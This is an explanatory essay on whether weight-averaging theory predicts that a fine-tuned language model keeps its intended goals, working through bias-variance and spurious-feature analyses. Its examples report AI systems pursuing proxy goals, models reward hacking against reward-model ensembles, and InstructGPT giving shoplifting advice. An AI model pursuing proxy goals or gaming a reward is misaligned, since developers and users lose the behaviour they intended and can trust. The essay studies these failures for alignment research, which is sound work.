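# Do theories of weight averaging predict whether a language model keeps its intended goals after narrow fine-tuning?

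## What is weight averaging, and what would it mean to keep a goal?

Weight averaging combines several neural networks with the same architecture into one by taking the mean, or a weighted mean, of their parameters. It takes a few lines of code, and with image classifiers it often produces a model that handles unfamiliar images better than any of the originals. Language models are also neural networks, and developers often train them further on narrow tasks, which can change their behavior far outside those tasks. The question is whether averaging would also help language models keep their intended goals, and whether the theories behind the image results give any reason to expect it.

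A network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them step by step to lower a loss, which measures how badly the outputs match the training data. Developers usually train in stages, starting with broad data, such as text or captioned images from the web, to get a pretrained model. For a chat assistant, they then train the model to behave as they intend, for instance to be useful and to refuse harmful requests, and get an aligned model. Fine-tuning is any further training that begins from the weights of an existing model, here called the starting model. Narrow fine-tuning uses data from one limited task or domain, such as summaries of legal contracts.

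A fine-tuned model eventually meets inputs unlike those in its training data. This is called distribution shift, and *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) divides it into two kinds. Under diversity shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of lemons might have to label drawings of lemons. Under correlation shift, the relation between input and right answer changes. A standard test colours handwritten digits so that colour predicts the label in training, then reverses that link at test time.

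### Averaging two sets of weights

The simplest average mixes a starting model with its own fine-tuned version:

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ_start + α·θ_tuned

Here θ is the full list of weights, and α, the interpolation coefficient, is the fine-tuned model's share of the average. The formula applies to each weight separately. If a weight is 0.2 in the starting model and 0.6 in the fine-tuned one, α = 0.25 gives 0.3. Setting α = 0 gives the starting model, α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and values in between give models on the straight line connecting them. Trying a different α requires another evaluation but no more training.

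There is no obvious reason why any point on this line should give a working model. If fine-tuning changes only the final, linear layer, averaging the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the two models' outputs. When all layers change, the results differ, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging can still work if the two networks share a starting point, but if they began training from different random weights, the average typically performs no better than random guessing.

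The present question started with a result from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They applied their method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), mainly to CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP can classify a picture without any fine-tuning, or "zero-shot", by checking which of several captions ("a photo of a lemon") matches it best. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on ImageNet and five shifted test sets: a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set, renditions such as paintings and sculptures, sketches, a set of everyday objects called ObjectNet, and natural photographs that an older network had misclassified. For the version of CLIP called ViT-B/16, accuracy changed with α as follows.

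| α | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot model) | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 63.0 |
| 0.40 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.50 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.70 | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 81.3 | 53.8 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet but lowered it by more than 4 on the shifted sets. An equal average of the weights from before and after fine-tuning beat both models on ImageNet and on each of the five shifted sets. Choosing one of the two models at random for each image would give an average accuracy of 74.8% on ImageNet and about 56% on the shifted sets, whereas the averaged network reaches 81.7% and 63.0%.

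The best α depends on which accuracy matters. Accuracy on the shifted sets peaks at 0.40 and ImageNet accuracy at around 0.70, and finding either peak requires test data of the relevant kind. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 without other information, but an equal mixture does not always beat both of the models it combines. With a larger model, BASIC-L, it scored 83.4% on the shifted sets, compared with 76.3% for the fine-tuned model and 84.1% for the zero-shot model. They studied only image classification, though they expect their findings to carry over to language.

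In the same paper, fine-tuning one model at two learning rates (the size of each training step) gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. Performance on the fine-tuning task therefore wasn't enough to tell how much the model had lost elsewhere.

### Behaviours, dispositions and goals

Accuracy is easy to score in these tests because every picture has a correct label. Goals are harder to score, partly because people use the word "goal" for things that need different tests.

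A behaviour is what a model does on one occasion, such as declining when a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as also declining when the request is about a car, is in another language, or appears inside a short story. A goal is an aim that explains why many otherwise unrelated actions go together. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical discussion of whether such systems have beliefs and desires, takes an example from Park and colleagues, who built simulated characters that run on a language model. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the character went on to hold a long series of conversations over the day. Without that goal, the conversations have little in common, and it is hard to explain why a party gradually took shape.

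A model could refuse the same requests because it aims to protect people, because it aims to earn high ratings, or because certain words in the prompt trigger a stock reply. An experiment that counts refusals before and after averaging measures the model's disposition to refuse, but we would need further evidence to tell which goal, if any, explains the refusals.

Researchers disagree about how much must be true inside a model before we can say it has goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a model's behaviour in some setting as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, without further tuning. The model needs no inner representation of the goal or desire to reach it, and the same behaviour may be consistent with several goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises a graded version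 of this view, in which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it is optimising for that goal.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, set a stricter standard by requiring an internal state that forms before the action, allows different means in different environments, and lasts while the action is under way. They found good candidates in a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The outputs of 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) encoded the next sub-task a few tokens before the model began to write it. When the researchers transplanted that encoding into a program in a different language, it triggered the same operation there about 87% of the time, counting partial matches, as judged by another language model.

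This is some of the better evidence that language models have anything like internal goals, but it concerns short sub-tasks spelled out in the prompt. The proposed explanation is that the model keeps going back to the prompt to work out what remains to be done. The model has no such text for a goal it learned in training, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to the goals at issue here.

Behaviour alone is weak evidence too. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents. A model may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a model with a bad goal may behave well whenever that happens to be useful to it. They tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B by having it steer through a grid to a target square.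 When the grid contained a key but no door for it to open, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. This could be a minor goal of collecting keys or plain distraction, and the movements look the same either way.

The undemanding definition from Shah and colleagues is the practical one for weight averaging because it applies to any model one can run. An intended goal is what the developers want the model to pursue, inside and outside the training situations. A model keeps that goal if it still acts in line with it after fine-tuning, including in situations where another aim would call for a different action. The model must also remain able to do what the goal requires. If averaging leaves a model unable to answer anything, its failure to answer a harmful request is not evidence of a good goal.

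That "other aim" is usually a proxy goal, which fits the training data as well as the intended goal does but differs from it elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect a model to learn a proxy when it correlates with the intended goal during training and is easier to learn. This happened with their CoinRun agents, which had always found a coin at the end of a game level and learned to head for the end instead of the coin.

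Shah and colleagues found that Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, followed a proxy for the intended goal. Their prompt contained ten worked dialogues in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression such as j + o − 6. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" and, after the user replied, correctly answered 8. The intended goal was to compute the answer with as few questions as possible, but the examples fitted "ask at least one question, then compute" just as well. Because the proxy came from the prompt and not from fine-tuning, the result shows that ambiguous examples can mislead a language model, but not how often fine-tuning does the same.

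### Three ways to harm an intended goal

Narrow fine-tuning can damage an intended goal by overwriting an old disposition, by supplying ambiguous data, or by supplying data that reward bad conduct.

Overwriting can happen without any bad examples in the training data. Suppose developers fine-tune an aligned model on contract summaries. The data contain no harmful requests, so fine-tuning doesn't train the model to comply with them, but it doesn't maintain the model's refusals either, and the weights that supported refusal may shift as a side effect. The nearest parallel among the image results is CLIP, whose accuracy on paintings, sculptures and other renditions fell from 77.6% to 65.6% after fine-tuning on ImageNet, though no one intended this. However, CLIP lost a recognition skill, and a disposition such as refusal may not erode in the same way.

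Training data is ambiguous when every example is correct but fits both the intended goal and a proxy. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book Alice's dinners with friends before the pandemic, when she always wanted a restaurant. "Book a restaurant" and "book whatever Alice prefers" both fit all of those bookings. More data of the same kind would not help, because the two goals lead to different bookings only when Alice wants something else.

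Data that reward bad conduct are a different problem, because the flaw is in the examples or the ratings, and the model has generalised correctly from them. The harm can also spread far beyond the training topic, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

The output alone may not show which of these happened. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave a user detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suspect that the training questions were ambiguous, because if nearly all of them were innocuous, "give an informative answer" fitted them as well as the intended goal did. But the people rating the answers had instructions to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the training signal itself was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that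 raters were split on such questions. Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

A theory of averaging may fit one kind of damage and not the others. An explanation of how averaging restored a skill that CLIP's starting model still had applies most directly to overwriting. It does not imply that averaging can select between two aims that fit the same data, or remove something that the data consistently reinforced.

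Researchers have offered three explanations for why averaging helps image classifiers. Ramé and colleagues attribute the gain to lower variance, because models from separate training runs make partly different errors on unfamiliar inputs and averaging cancels some of the differences. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that the models rely on different spurious features and that mixing many of them weakens each one. A spurious feature is an input property, such as a grassy background, that predicts the right answer ("cow") in training but not reliably elsewhere. The third explanation, a geometric one, is that averaging works when the weights lie close together or are at least linearly connected, meaning the loss stays low all along the straight line between them.

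## Does the bias and variance account predict that averaging removes a proxy goal?

Ramé and colleagues base their variance explanation on a formula that splits the expected error of a weight average into four parts. They derived it for image classifiers, but it works for any model whose output can be compared with a right answer. To apply it to a proxy goal, we can take the right answer to be whatever a model with the intended goal would do. The formula then predicts that averaging many fine-tuned models will weaken a proxy that only some of them learned, but not one that all of them learned.

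### From averaged weights to averaged outputs

The derivation starts from ensembles, an older technique that runs several models on the same input and averages their outputs. Ensembles are easier to analyse than weight averages, so the first step is to show that the two techniques give nearly the same result when the models' weights are close together.

Model m has weights θ_avg + Δ_m, where θ_avg is the average of all the models' weights and Δ_m is the model's displacement from that average. If the displacement is small, the model's output on an input is roughly the output at θ_avg, plus a term linear in Δ_m, plus a remainder that grows with the square of the displacement. Averaging the models' outputs cancels the linear terms, because displacements from a mean sum to zero. The ensemble and the weight average therefore differ only by a remainder of order Δ², where Δ is the size of the largest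 displacement.

Ramé and colleagues checked this on OfficeHome, a set of pictures in four styles. They trained on clip art, product pictures and photographs, and tested on art. Twenty models with the same starting weights and similar training settings scored 67.3% as a weight average and 66.1% as an ensemble. When the training settings varied widely, the scores were 56.6% and 64.3%, so the approximation failed. The formula doesn't predict whether models with different goals have weights close enough together for the approximation to hold.

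### The four terms

Imagine repeating a fine-tuning run many times, each time with a fresh sample of training data and fresh random choices. On a given input, the runs produce somewhat different outputs. Bias is the right answer minus the mean output of all these runs. Variance is the average squared distance between one run's output and that mean. Covariance is the average product of two runs' deviations from the mean, and it is high when runs that stray tend to stray together. For an average of M models,

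expected error = bias² + variance/M + (M − 1)/M · covariance + locality

where locality stands for the remainder of order Δ².

Bias doesn't depend on M, the number of models averaged. If single runs output 0.4 on average when the right answer is 1, an average of a hundred runs also outputs 0.4 on average. Averaging can reduce the variance, however. If the runs are independent, the covariance is zero and the average has 1/M the variance of a single model. If they all give identical outputs, the covariance equals the variance, the two terms add up to the variance of a single model, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

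Leaving locality aside, the expected gain over a single run is (M − 1)/M · (variance − covariance). Covariance can't exceed variance, so the gain is never negative. A weight average is therefore expected to do at least as well as a randomly picked member, but it isn't guaranteed to beat its best member.

The result relies on two main assumptions. The first is that error is measured as squared error, though Ramé and colleagues expect the result to extend to other measures. The second is that the runs are identically distributed, meaning that each run's data, settings and random seeds are drawn from the same distribution. The runs don't have to be independent.

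Results from language models give some support to this general pattern. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a law in which the average loss of k merged models falls towards a floor, with the excess above the floor shrinking as 1/k, and reports that the law closely fits the results of four merging methods. The floor could include an error that all the models share, but it could equally reflect a lack of skill.

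### How the two kinds of shift enter

Ramé and colleagues go on to link bias to correlation shift and variance to diversity shift. Each link needs further assumptions.

The bias analysis assumes that the training labels contain no noise and that the network is large enough, with enough data, for its mean output to match the right answers on the training distribution. Apart from a small remainder, the squared bias on new data then has two parts. The first, correlation shift, comes from inputs that could have occurred in training. The model has learned the old answer for these inputs, so the error is the squared difference between the old answer and the new one. The second, support mismatch, comes from inputs that could not have occurred in training. The training data do not constrain the answer there, so the mean output may be anything.

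The variance analysis assumes the kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves like a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from its data. It also assumes that the starting weights and the training set are fixed, and that the training inputs barely resemble one another. Under these conditions, the variance grows with a measure of the distance between the training inputs and the test inputs, and does not depend on the labels. Intuitively, runs that agree on familiar inputs differ on unfamiliar ones because training has not constrained their outputs there.

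A language model fine-tuned on a narrow task probably doesn't meet the kernel conditions. The four-term formula doesn't need them, though, and would still hold if variance turned out to be only loosely linked to diversity shift.

In short form, the theory implies that averaging helps under diversity shift and fails under correlation shift, which is a poor guide to proxy goals. The CoinRun agents, for example, learned to head for the end of the level because the coin had always been there. Levels with the coin elsewhere could not occur in training, so they fall under support mismatch, a form of bias, which averaging doesn't reduce. The short form instead suggests that averaging should help, because moving the coin creates new inputs without changing the right behaviour and so counts as diversity shift.

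The same holds for proxy goals in general. Two goals that fit the training data equally well can lead to different actions only in situations missing from that data. In those situations, the runs may differ from one another, which is variance, or they may all follow the proxy, which is bias. The kind of shift doesn't determine which happens.

Earlier training may help. Ramé and colleagues describe pretraining as the way to control support mismatch, because inputs that look new in raw form may look familiar in the features a pretrained network has learned. An aligned language model was trained on far more situations than its narrow fine-tuning data contain, so a situation missing from those data may still resemble one from its earlier training.

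### DomainBed and ColoredMNIST

The image experiments fit the short form well. They use DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. Researchers train on all but one domain and test on the one left out. Diversity shift dominates in all five collections. Choosing the best of 20 runs by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains gave a mean score of 65.6%, and the best earlier method scored 66.9%. Averaging the weights of the 20 runs gave 67.6%, and averaging 60 runs gave 68.0%. The gain from averaging 20 runs ranged from 0.3 points on one collection to 3.1 on another.

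ColoredMNIST, the test with coloured digits, is dominated by correlation shift. The task is to tell digits below five from the rest, but its designers flip a quarter of the labels at random. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) explains that the digit's shape therefore gives the right label only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in about 90% of cases in one training domain and 80% in the other, but in only about 10% in the test domain. A classifier that followed colour alone would score about 10% in the test domain, compared with 75% for one that identified every digit's shape correctly.

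The table gives accuracy on the reversed-colour domain. The two columns differ in which data the researchers used to choose between training runs or settings.

| Method | Chosen on training domains (%) | Chosen on test domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, one model | 10.3 | 21.5 |
| Weight average of 20 models | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Ensemble of the same size | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Fishr | 10.1 | 58.9 |

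Scores near 10% suggest that nearly every run relied on colour, and averaging twenty such runs produces another model that relies on colour. The ensemble did no better, so merging the weights did not cause the failure.

The drop from 21.5% to 10.6% in the second column reflects how the models were selected, rather than harm done by averaging. Someone who can see test accuracy can pick an unusual run that relied less on colour, whereas a uniform average includes every run. A variant that added a model only when it improved accuracy on the selection data also scored 21.5%.

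Fishr is an invariance method, which steers training towards features whose relation to the label stays the same across the training domains. It reached 58.9%, but only when the researchers chose its settings using the reversed-colour domain. When they chose settings using the training domains, it scored 10.1%, no better than plain training. In *OoD-Bench* (2021), the comparison that introduced the two kinds of shift, another invariance method, IRM, had the best accuracy on ColoredMNIST but failed to beat plain training on two other datasets with spurious correlations.

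For goals, finding the runs that kept the intended goal would similarly require test situations in which the goals lead to different actions. However, ColoredMNIST is a hard case, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so training favours colour in every run. If a proxy goal fits the training data only as well as the intended goal does, only some runs might learn the proxy.

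### A proxy that some runs learn

Suppose that a share q of independent fine-tuning runs learns the proxy and the rest learn the intended goal. In some test situation, the intended goal calls for output 1 and the proxy for output 0. The mean output across runs is 1 − q, so the bias is q. The variance of a single run is q(1 − q), and the covariance is zero because the runs are independent. If the weights lie close enough for locality to be negligible, the expected error of an average of M models is

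q² + q(1 − q)/M

| Share of runs with the proxy (q) | One model | Ten models | Limit for many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.111 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.819 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let q be the share of runs that learn the proxy. Averaging ten models removes nearly two thirds of the error at q = 0.3, less than a tenth at q = 0.9, and none at q = 1. The same proxy contributes to both bias and variance, and the balance shifts from nearly all variance when few runs learn it to all bias when every run does.

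Averaging reduces the error less when the runs are correlated. If what each pair of runs learns has correlation ρ, the covariance is ρ·q(1 − q). With q = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, averaging ten models reduces the error to about 0.21, compared with 0.111 for independent runs. With ρ = 1, averaging does not reduce the error.

### When the output becomes a choice

Under squared error, an averaged output of 0.7 counts as nearly right, but a system that has to act often can't take 70% of an action. Suppose the system rounds, choosing the intended action whenever the averaged output is above one half. It then fails exactly when most of the averaged runs learned the proxy. With eleven runs (an odd number avoids ties), the chance of failure at q = 0.3 is about 8%, compared with 30% for a single run. With 101 runs it is below one in 10,000. So rounding can almost completely remove a proxy that only a minority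 of runs learn, even though the squared error of the unrounded average never falls below 0.09.

At q = 0.9, rounding makes matters worse. A single run acts correctly one time in ten, but the majority of eleven does so about three times in 10,000. The right answers came only from variation among the runs, which averaging removes. An average is guaranteed to do at least as well as a random member under squared error, but not under right-or-wrong scoring. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) proves that under right-or-wrong scoring, whether combining models helps or hurts necessarily depends on what the right answer is.

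Language models are another case because they usually sample from the probabilities they output. If the averaged model assigns the intended action the mean of its members' probabilities, its expected failure rate is q for any M, so averaging only spreads the failures evenly instead of concentrating them in some models. This case is idealised, since the network computes raw scores before converting them to probabilities, and averaging weights may not produce the mean of the probabilities. Still, whether the theory predicts an improvement depends partly on how the system turns outputs into actions, which the four-term formula leaves out.

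### How often runs share a proxy

The number of runs that follow a proxy can depend on the test, even for the same set of models. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. The agents then chose between a line of another colour and a yellow gem. When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the gem. When it was green, many preferred the line and others the gem.

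The reason seems to be that the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either channel. The researchers think that agents relying on the green channel chose the green line and that those relying on the red channel chose the gem. If the line was the intended goal, the error was mostly bias with a red line but had a large share of variance with a green line, although the training was the same. The share q therefore depends on both the training procedure and the test situation, so one test can't establish it.

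Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Averaging should help most when the preference is this rare. At q = 1/512, averaging ten independent runs would cut the expected squared error roughly tenfold. But these agents started from different random weights, so averaging their weights would probably have ruined their performance, and the calculation applies only to an ensemble.

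Language models have shown shared errors in a related setting, when developers train them as reward models to predict how people would rate an answer. Another language model trained to earn high scores from a reward model may learn to exploit its mistakes, a failure known as reward hacking. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) combined the scores of several reward models to make this harder. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when the members came from separate pretraining runs and not just separate fine-tuning runs. But some kinds of reward hacking survived because every member had similar error patterns.

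*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for an ensemble of language models acting as evaluators. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. Both studies combined scores rather than weights, so locality was not a factor, and the remaining errors are the kind the bias term describes.

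Whether such an error counts as bias or covariance in the formula depends on what varies between the imagined repetitions. If every run begins from the same aligned model, anything in that model that favours the proxy pushes all the runs the same way and counts as bias. If each repetition also draws a new pretrained model, the same tendency appears as covariance among the runs that share one. Averaging runs from a single starting model does not remove it in either case. This puts weight averaging at a disadvantage, because it needs a shared starting model to keep the weights close, and the finding of Eisenstein and colleagues suggests that errors differ more between models that were pretrained separately.

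Training runs can differ somewhat and still share a starting point. On the art domain of OfficeHome, Ramé and colleagues averaged 60 models trained with three different objectives and reached 69.1% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for 60 models trained with one objective. Different objectives or datasets might also make runs less likely to learn the same proxy, though an accuracy gain on images is weak evidence for that.

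A shared proxy is also hard to notice. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement among judges can reveal errors specific to one judge but not an error they all share. By the same reasoning, comparing fine-tuned models could expose a proxy at q = 0.3 but not at q = 1, where the models would all agree. Only experiments on separate fine-tuning runs of a language model can show whether the runs do agree on a proxy.

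### A starting model and its fine-tune

So far the models in the average have come from separate runs of one procedure. Interpolation, as in WiSE-FT, averages a fine-tuned model with one that hasn't been fine-tuned. The two are not identically distributed, so the theorem doesn't directly cover this case.

Ramé and colleagues faced a similar problem when averaging checkpoints, the saved states of a model at successive points in one run, because later checkpoints have had more training. They solved it by treating the checkpoints as drawn in random order, which gives each draw the same distribution and leaves the average unchanged. This also works formally for an equal mixture of a starting model and its fine-tune, but the result is uninformative. The mean output of a draw is then the midpoint between the two models' outputs, and the variance and covariance terms cancel exactly, so the formula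 reduces to the error of that midpoint plus the locality term. The guarantee then compares the mixture with a random choice between the two models, which gives no assurance that the mixture beats the aligned model.

The bias term can be worked out directly for any α. If the starting model's bias on some input is b_start and the fine-tuned model's is b_tuned, the bias of the interpolated model, again ignoring locality, is

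(1 − α)·b_start + α·b_tuned

Interpolation takes a weighted mean of two different numbers, so it can change bias, unlike averaging identically distributed runs. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) similarly argues that changing the weight given to each language-model checkpoint in an average generally changes the bias. Equal weights therefore minimise the total error only under special conditions, such as when the selected checkpoints have the same mean position.

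Suppose the starting model gives the intended output, 1, and fine-tuning produces the proxy output, 0, in a share q of runs. If the interpolated model gives the fine-tuned model weight α, its expected squared error is α²q. At α = 0.5 this is a quarter of the fine-tuned model's error, even when q = 1 and averaging any number of fine-tuned models would not reduce the error. If the system rounds its output and fine-tuning has produced the proxy, the system takes the intended action when α is below one half and the proxy action when α is above it.

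The gain comes entirely from the starting model, which already had the right answer. On an input where only the fine-tuned model is right, such as one from the narrow task, the same arithmetic gives an error of (1 − α)², so interpolation weakens the new skill along with the proxy. If the starting model already pursued the proxy, interpolating between the two models would bring no benefit.

Averaging can also dilute a good disposition. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned separate copies of small Qwen 3.5 models on five domains, including safety, and merged the five copies. A plain average gives the one copy trained on safety data a fifth of the weight. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, plain averaging never produced a refusal rate above 25.5% on a set of harmful requests. TIES, a merging method that drops small weight changes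 and resolves conflicts over the direction of change, reached 68.5%. The study measured refusals rather than the models' goals.

The same experiment is one of the few that apply the four-term decomposition to language models, and its results fit the theory awkwardly. As training continued past the point of lowest validation loss, bias fell while variance and covariance rose. Plain averaging lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy on average by the time the copies had trained for five times the optimal number of steps, though one might expect it to handle the extra variance if it were good at removing variance. The rise in covariance may explain part of this loss. But the copies had also trained on different data for different tasks, so they were not identically distributed, and Kozodoi and colleagues describe their bias-variance account as an explanatory hypothesis, not a proven mechanism.

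## Does mixing different spurious features help when there is one proxy?

Lin and colleagues found that the average of a pretrained and a fine-tuned CLIP model correctly classified many images that both models had got wrong, which they call the false-false-true pattern. So the average's gain can't come only from one model being right where the other is wrong.

To find it, they sorted the images in each test set into eight groups, according to whether each of the two models and their average gave the right label. The group where both models were wrong and the average was right was much larger than the group with the reverse pattern, especially on the shifted test sets. The reverse pattern made up about 0.5% of every set, which gives a rough idea of how much the randomness of merging weights can do on its own.

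### How two wrong answers average to a right one

Their explanation starts from the features each model uses. An invariant feature is a property of the input, such as an animal's shape, that predicts the right answer everywhere. Spurious features can predict it just as reliably in training. Suppose the training photographs show camels with brown fur on sand, cows with dotted fur on grass, and black dogs on a floor. One model learns shape and background, another learns shape and fur, and both classify the training photographs perfectly.

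Both models now see a brown dog on grass. Their scores (called logits) are listed in the order dog, cow, camel. The model that relies on the background gives (0.4, 0.6, 0) and answers "cow". The model that relies on fur gives (0.4, 0, 0.6) and answers "camel". Averaging the two sets of scores gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the answer is "dog". The average is right because both models gave some support to "dog" and their errors went to different wrong answers.

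Averaging can correct an error that both models make only if there are at least three possible answers. If there are only two and both models score the wrong one higher, the average of their scores must also favour the wrong one. A choice between the intended action and a single proxy action has only two possible answers, as did ColoredMNIST. Averaging weights instead of outputs could occasionally break this rule, because networks are not linear, but the theory gives no reason to expect that to favour the intended action.

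### Four invariant and six spurious features

Lin and colleagues turn the example into a small mathematical model with three classes, four invariant features and six spurious ones. Two classifiers each learn two invariant and three spurious features, with no overlap. In training, every spurious feature matches the right class. Under distribution shift, each spurious feature keeps its match with probability 1 − p and otherwise matches a class chosen at random from the three, so it matches any particular wrong class with probability p/3.

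Suppose the right answer is "dog", and every feature adds one point to the class it matches. A single classifier always gives "dog" two points from its invariant features. It fails outright if all three spurious features match the same wrong class, which has probability 2p³/27. If two match one wrong class and the third matches the other, the scores tie at two points each, and the classifier is right half the time. Ties have probability 2p³/9. The expected accuracy is therefore

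1 − 2p³/27 − ½ · 2p³/9 = 1 − 5p³/27

At p = 0.9 this is 0.865. The paper's main text gives 1 − p³/9, or 0.919, which counts ties but omits outright failures. The proof in the paper's appendix gives the lower figure, and the paper's simulation gives 0.866.

The average of the two classifiers has four invariant features, so "dog" starts with four points. At least four of the six spurious features must now match the same wrong class before the average can go wrong. Its accuracy is

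1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729

which is 0.973 at p = 0.9. The error rate has fallen from 13.5% to 2.7%, although the average relies on twice as many spurious features as either classifier. The points from invariant features always go to the same class and add up, while those from spurious features tend to scatter.

These figures are averages over all the ways the spurious features might shift. In the worst case, all six match the same wrong class, and the averaged model gives that class six points and the right class four. Lin and colleagues prefer the average case because a worst-case analysis can't explain why averaging works so well on real images. The worst case may matter more for a model's goals, since a user could deliberately arrange the misleading cues.

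### Thirty-two colours and one colour

To test the idea on trained networks, the researchers built MultiColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digit images that each contain 32 colour patches. In training, each patch's colour identifies the digit, and the colour code differs between patches. In testing, each patch independently takes a random colour with probability p. They also built SingleColorMNIST, which is the same except that all 32 patches in an image share one colour.

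At p = 0.80, two small networks trained on MultiColorMNIST from different random starting weights scored 48.6% and 49.3%, and an ensemble that averaged their outputs scored 55.25%. On SingleColorMNIST, the two networks scored 27.9% and 28.1%, and their ensemble scored 27.9%. In further runs at p = 0.80, larger ensembles widened the gap.

| Networks in the ensemble | MultiColorMNIST (%) | SingleColorMNIST (%) |
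|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 62.0 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 63.5 | 27.7 |
| 16 | 64.9 | 27.8 |

The researchers also blacked out patches one at a time to see which ones changed a network's prediction. On MultiColorMNIST, each network relied on only some of the patches, and the ensemble relied on more.

The SingleColorMNIST scores are almost exactly what a network would get by ignoring the digit and using only the colour. At p = 0.8, the colour is right 20% of the time because the link holds and another 8% by chance, so such a network would score 28%. Every network seems to have learned the same shortcut, and an ensemble of sixteen does no better than one.

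The gain on MultiColorMNIST also depends on the test patches matching the right digit more often than any other digit, even though they are unreliable. At p = 0.8, each patch has the right digit's colour 28% of the time and any particular wrong digit's colour only 8% of the time. Using more patches therefore helps, because their errors don't all favour the same wrong digit.

Both tests used ensembles. The researchers had no suitable pretrained model for these images, so they left weight averaging on them to future work.

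### Several shortcuts or one goal

Suppose developers fine-tune an aligned model to handle customer complaints by offering a refund, sending a replacement or passing the case to a person. One run might learn to rely partly on how angry the message sounds, another on its length, and a third on the product's name. All three also learn something about what the customer needs. As in MultiColorMNIST, the shortcuts lead to different mistakes on unusual complaints, so averaging the models should weaken each shortcut.

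Now suppose, in a setup resembling SingleColorMNIST, that the right decision in the training data was always the one that closed the case fastest. All three runs could learn to close cases fast. They would then make the same mistake on a complaint where a fast closure would harm the customer, and so would their average.

The runs might detect the fastest option in different ways, one from the wording of company policy and another from past cases. Averaging models with different internal features helps only if those features lead to different errors. In SingleColorMNIST, two networks could have looked at different patches out of the 32, but every patch in an image had the same colour.

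The analogy is also looser because the theory concerns class labels, whereas a goal guides a long sequence of actions. If spurious features varied independently from step to step, averaging would help more on longer tasks. With the accuracies calculated above, a single classifier would get 20 steps in a row right about 6% of the time (0.865²⁰), and the average about 58% (0.973²⁰). But a proxy goal correlates errors across steps. An agent that aims to close cases fast may choose a quick reply, skip a check and mark the case as solved, all for the same reason.

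Averaging could still help if separate runs learned different proxy goals. A run that aims to close cases fast and a run that aims to avoid refunds may make different mistakes, and the intended action may be the second choice of both. This is like the animal example, with goals in place of backgrounds and fur. But the averaged model has to act coherently over many steps, and the theory doesn't describe how a model with two half-strength goals behaves. It might follow the intended goal throughout, or alternate between the proxies as the situation changes.

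### Weight averaging keeps what the models share

In the model of Lin and colleagues, ensembling two classifiers gives the same result as averaging their weights unless the classifiers share features. This exception matters for a proxy that every run learns, because the classifiers would share it.

Each classifier has two layers, one that selects features and one that scores them. Averaging the weights of two classifiers averages both layers, and the output depends on the product of the layers. A feature that only one classifier learned has half its strength in each layer, so its effect on the output falls to a quarter, compared with half in an ensemble. A feature that both learned keeps its full effect. Weight averaging therefore favours shared features more strongly than ensembling does.

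Weight averaging helps if the shared features are the invariant ones. In one calculated case, two classifiers each had 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, and they shared 4 of the invariant features and 1 of the spurious ones. Each classifier alone had an accuracy of 94.3%, compared with 98.3% for the ensemble and 99.2% for the weight average.

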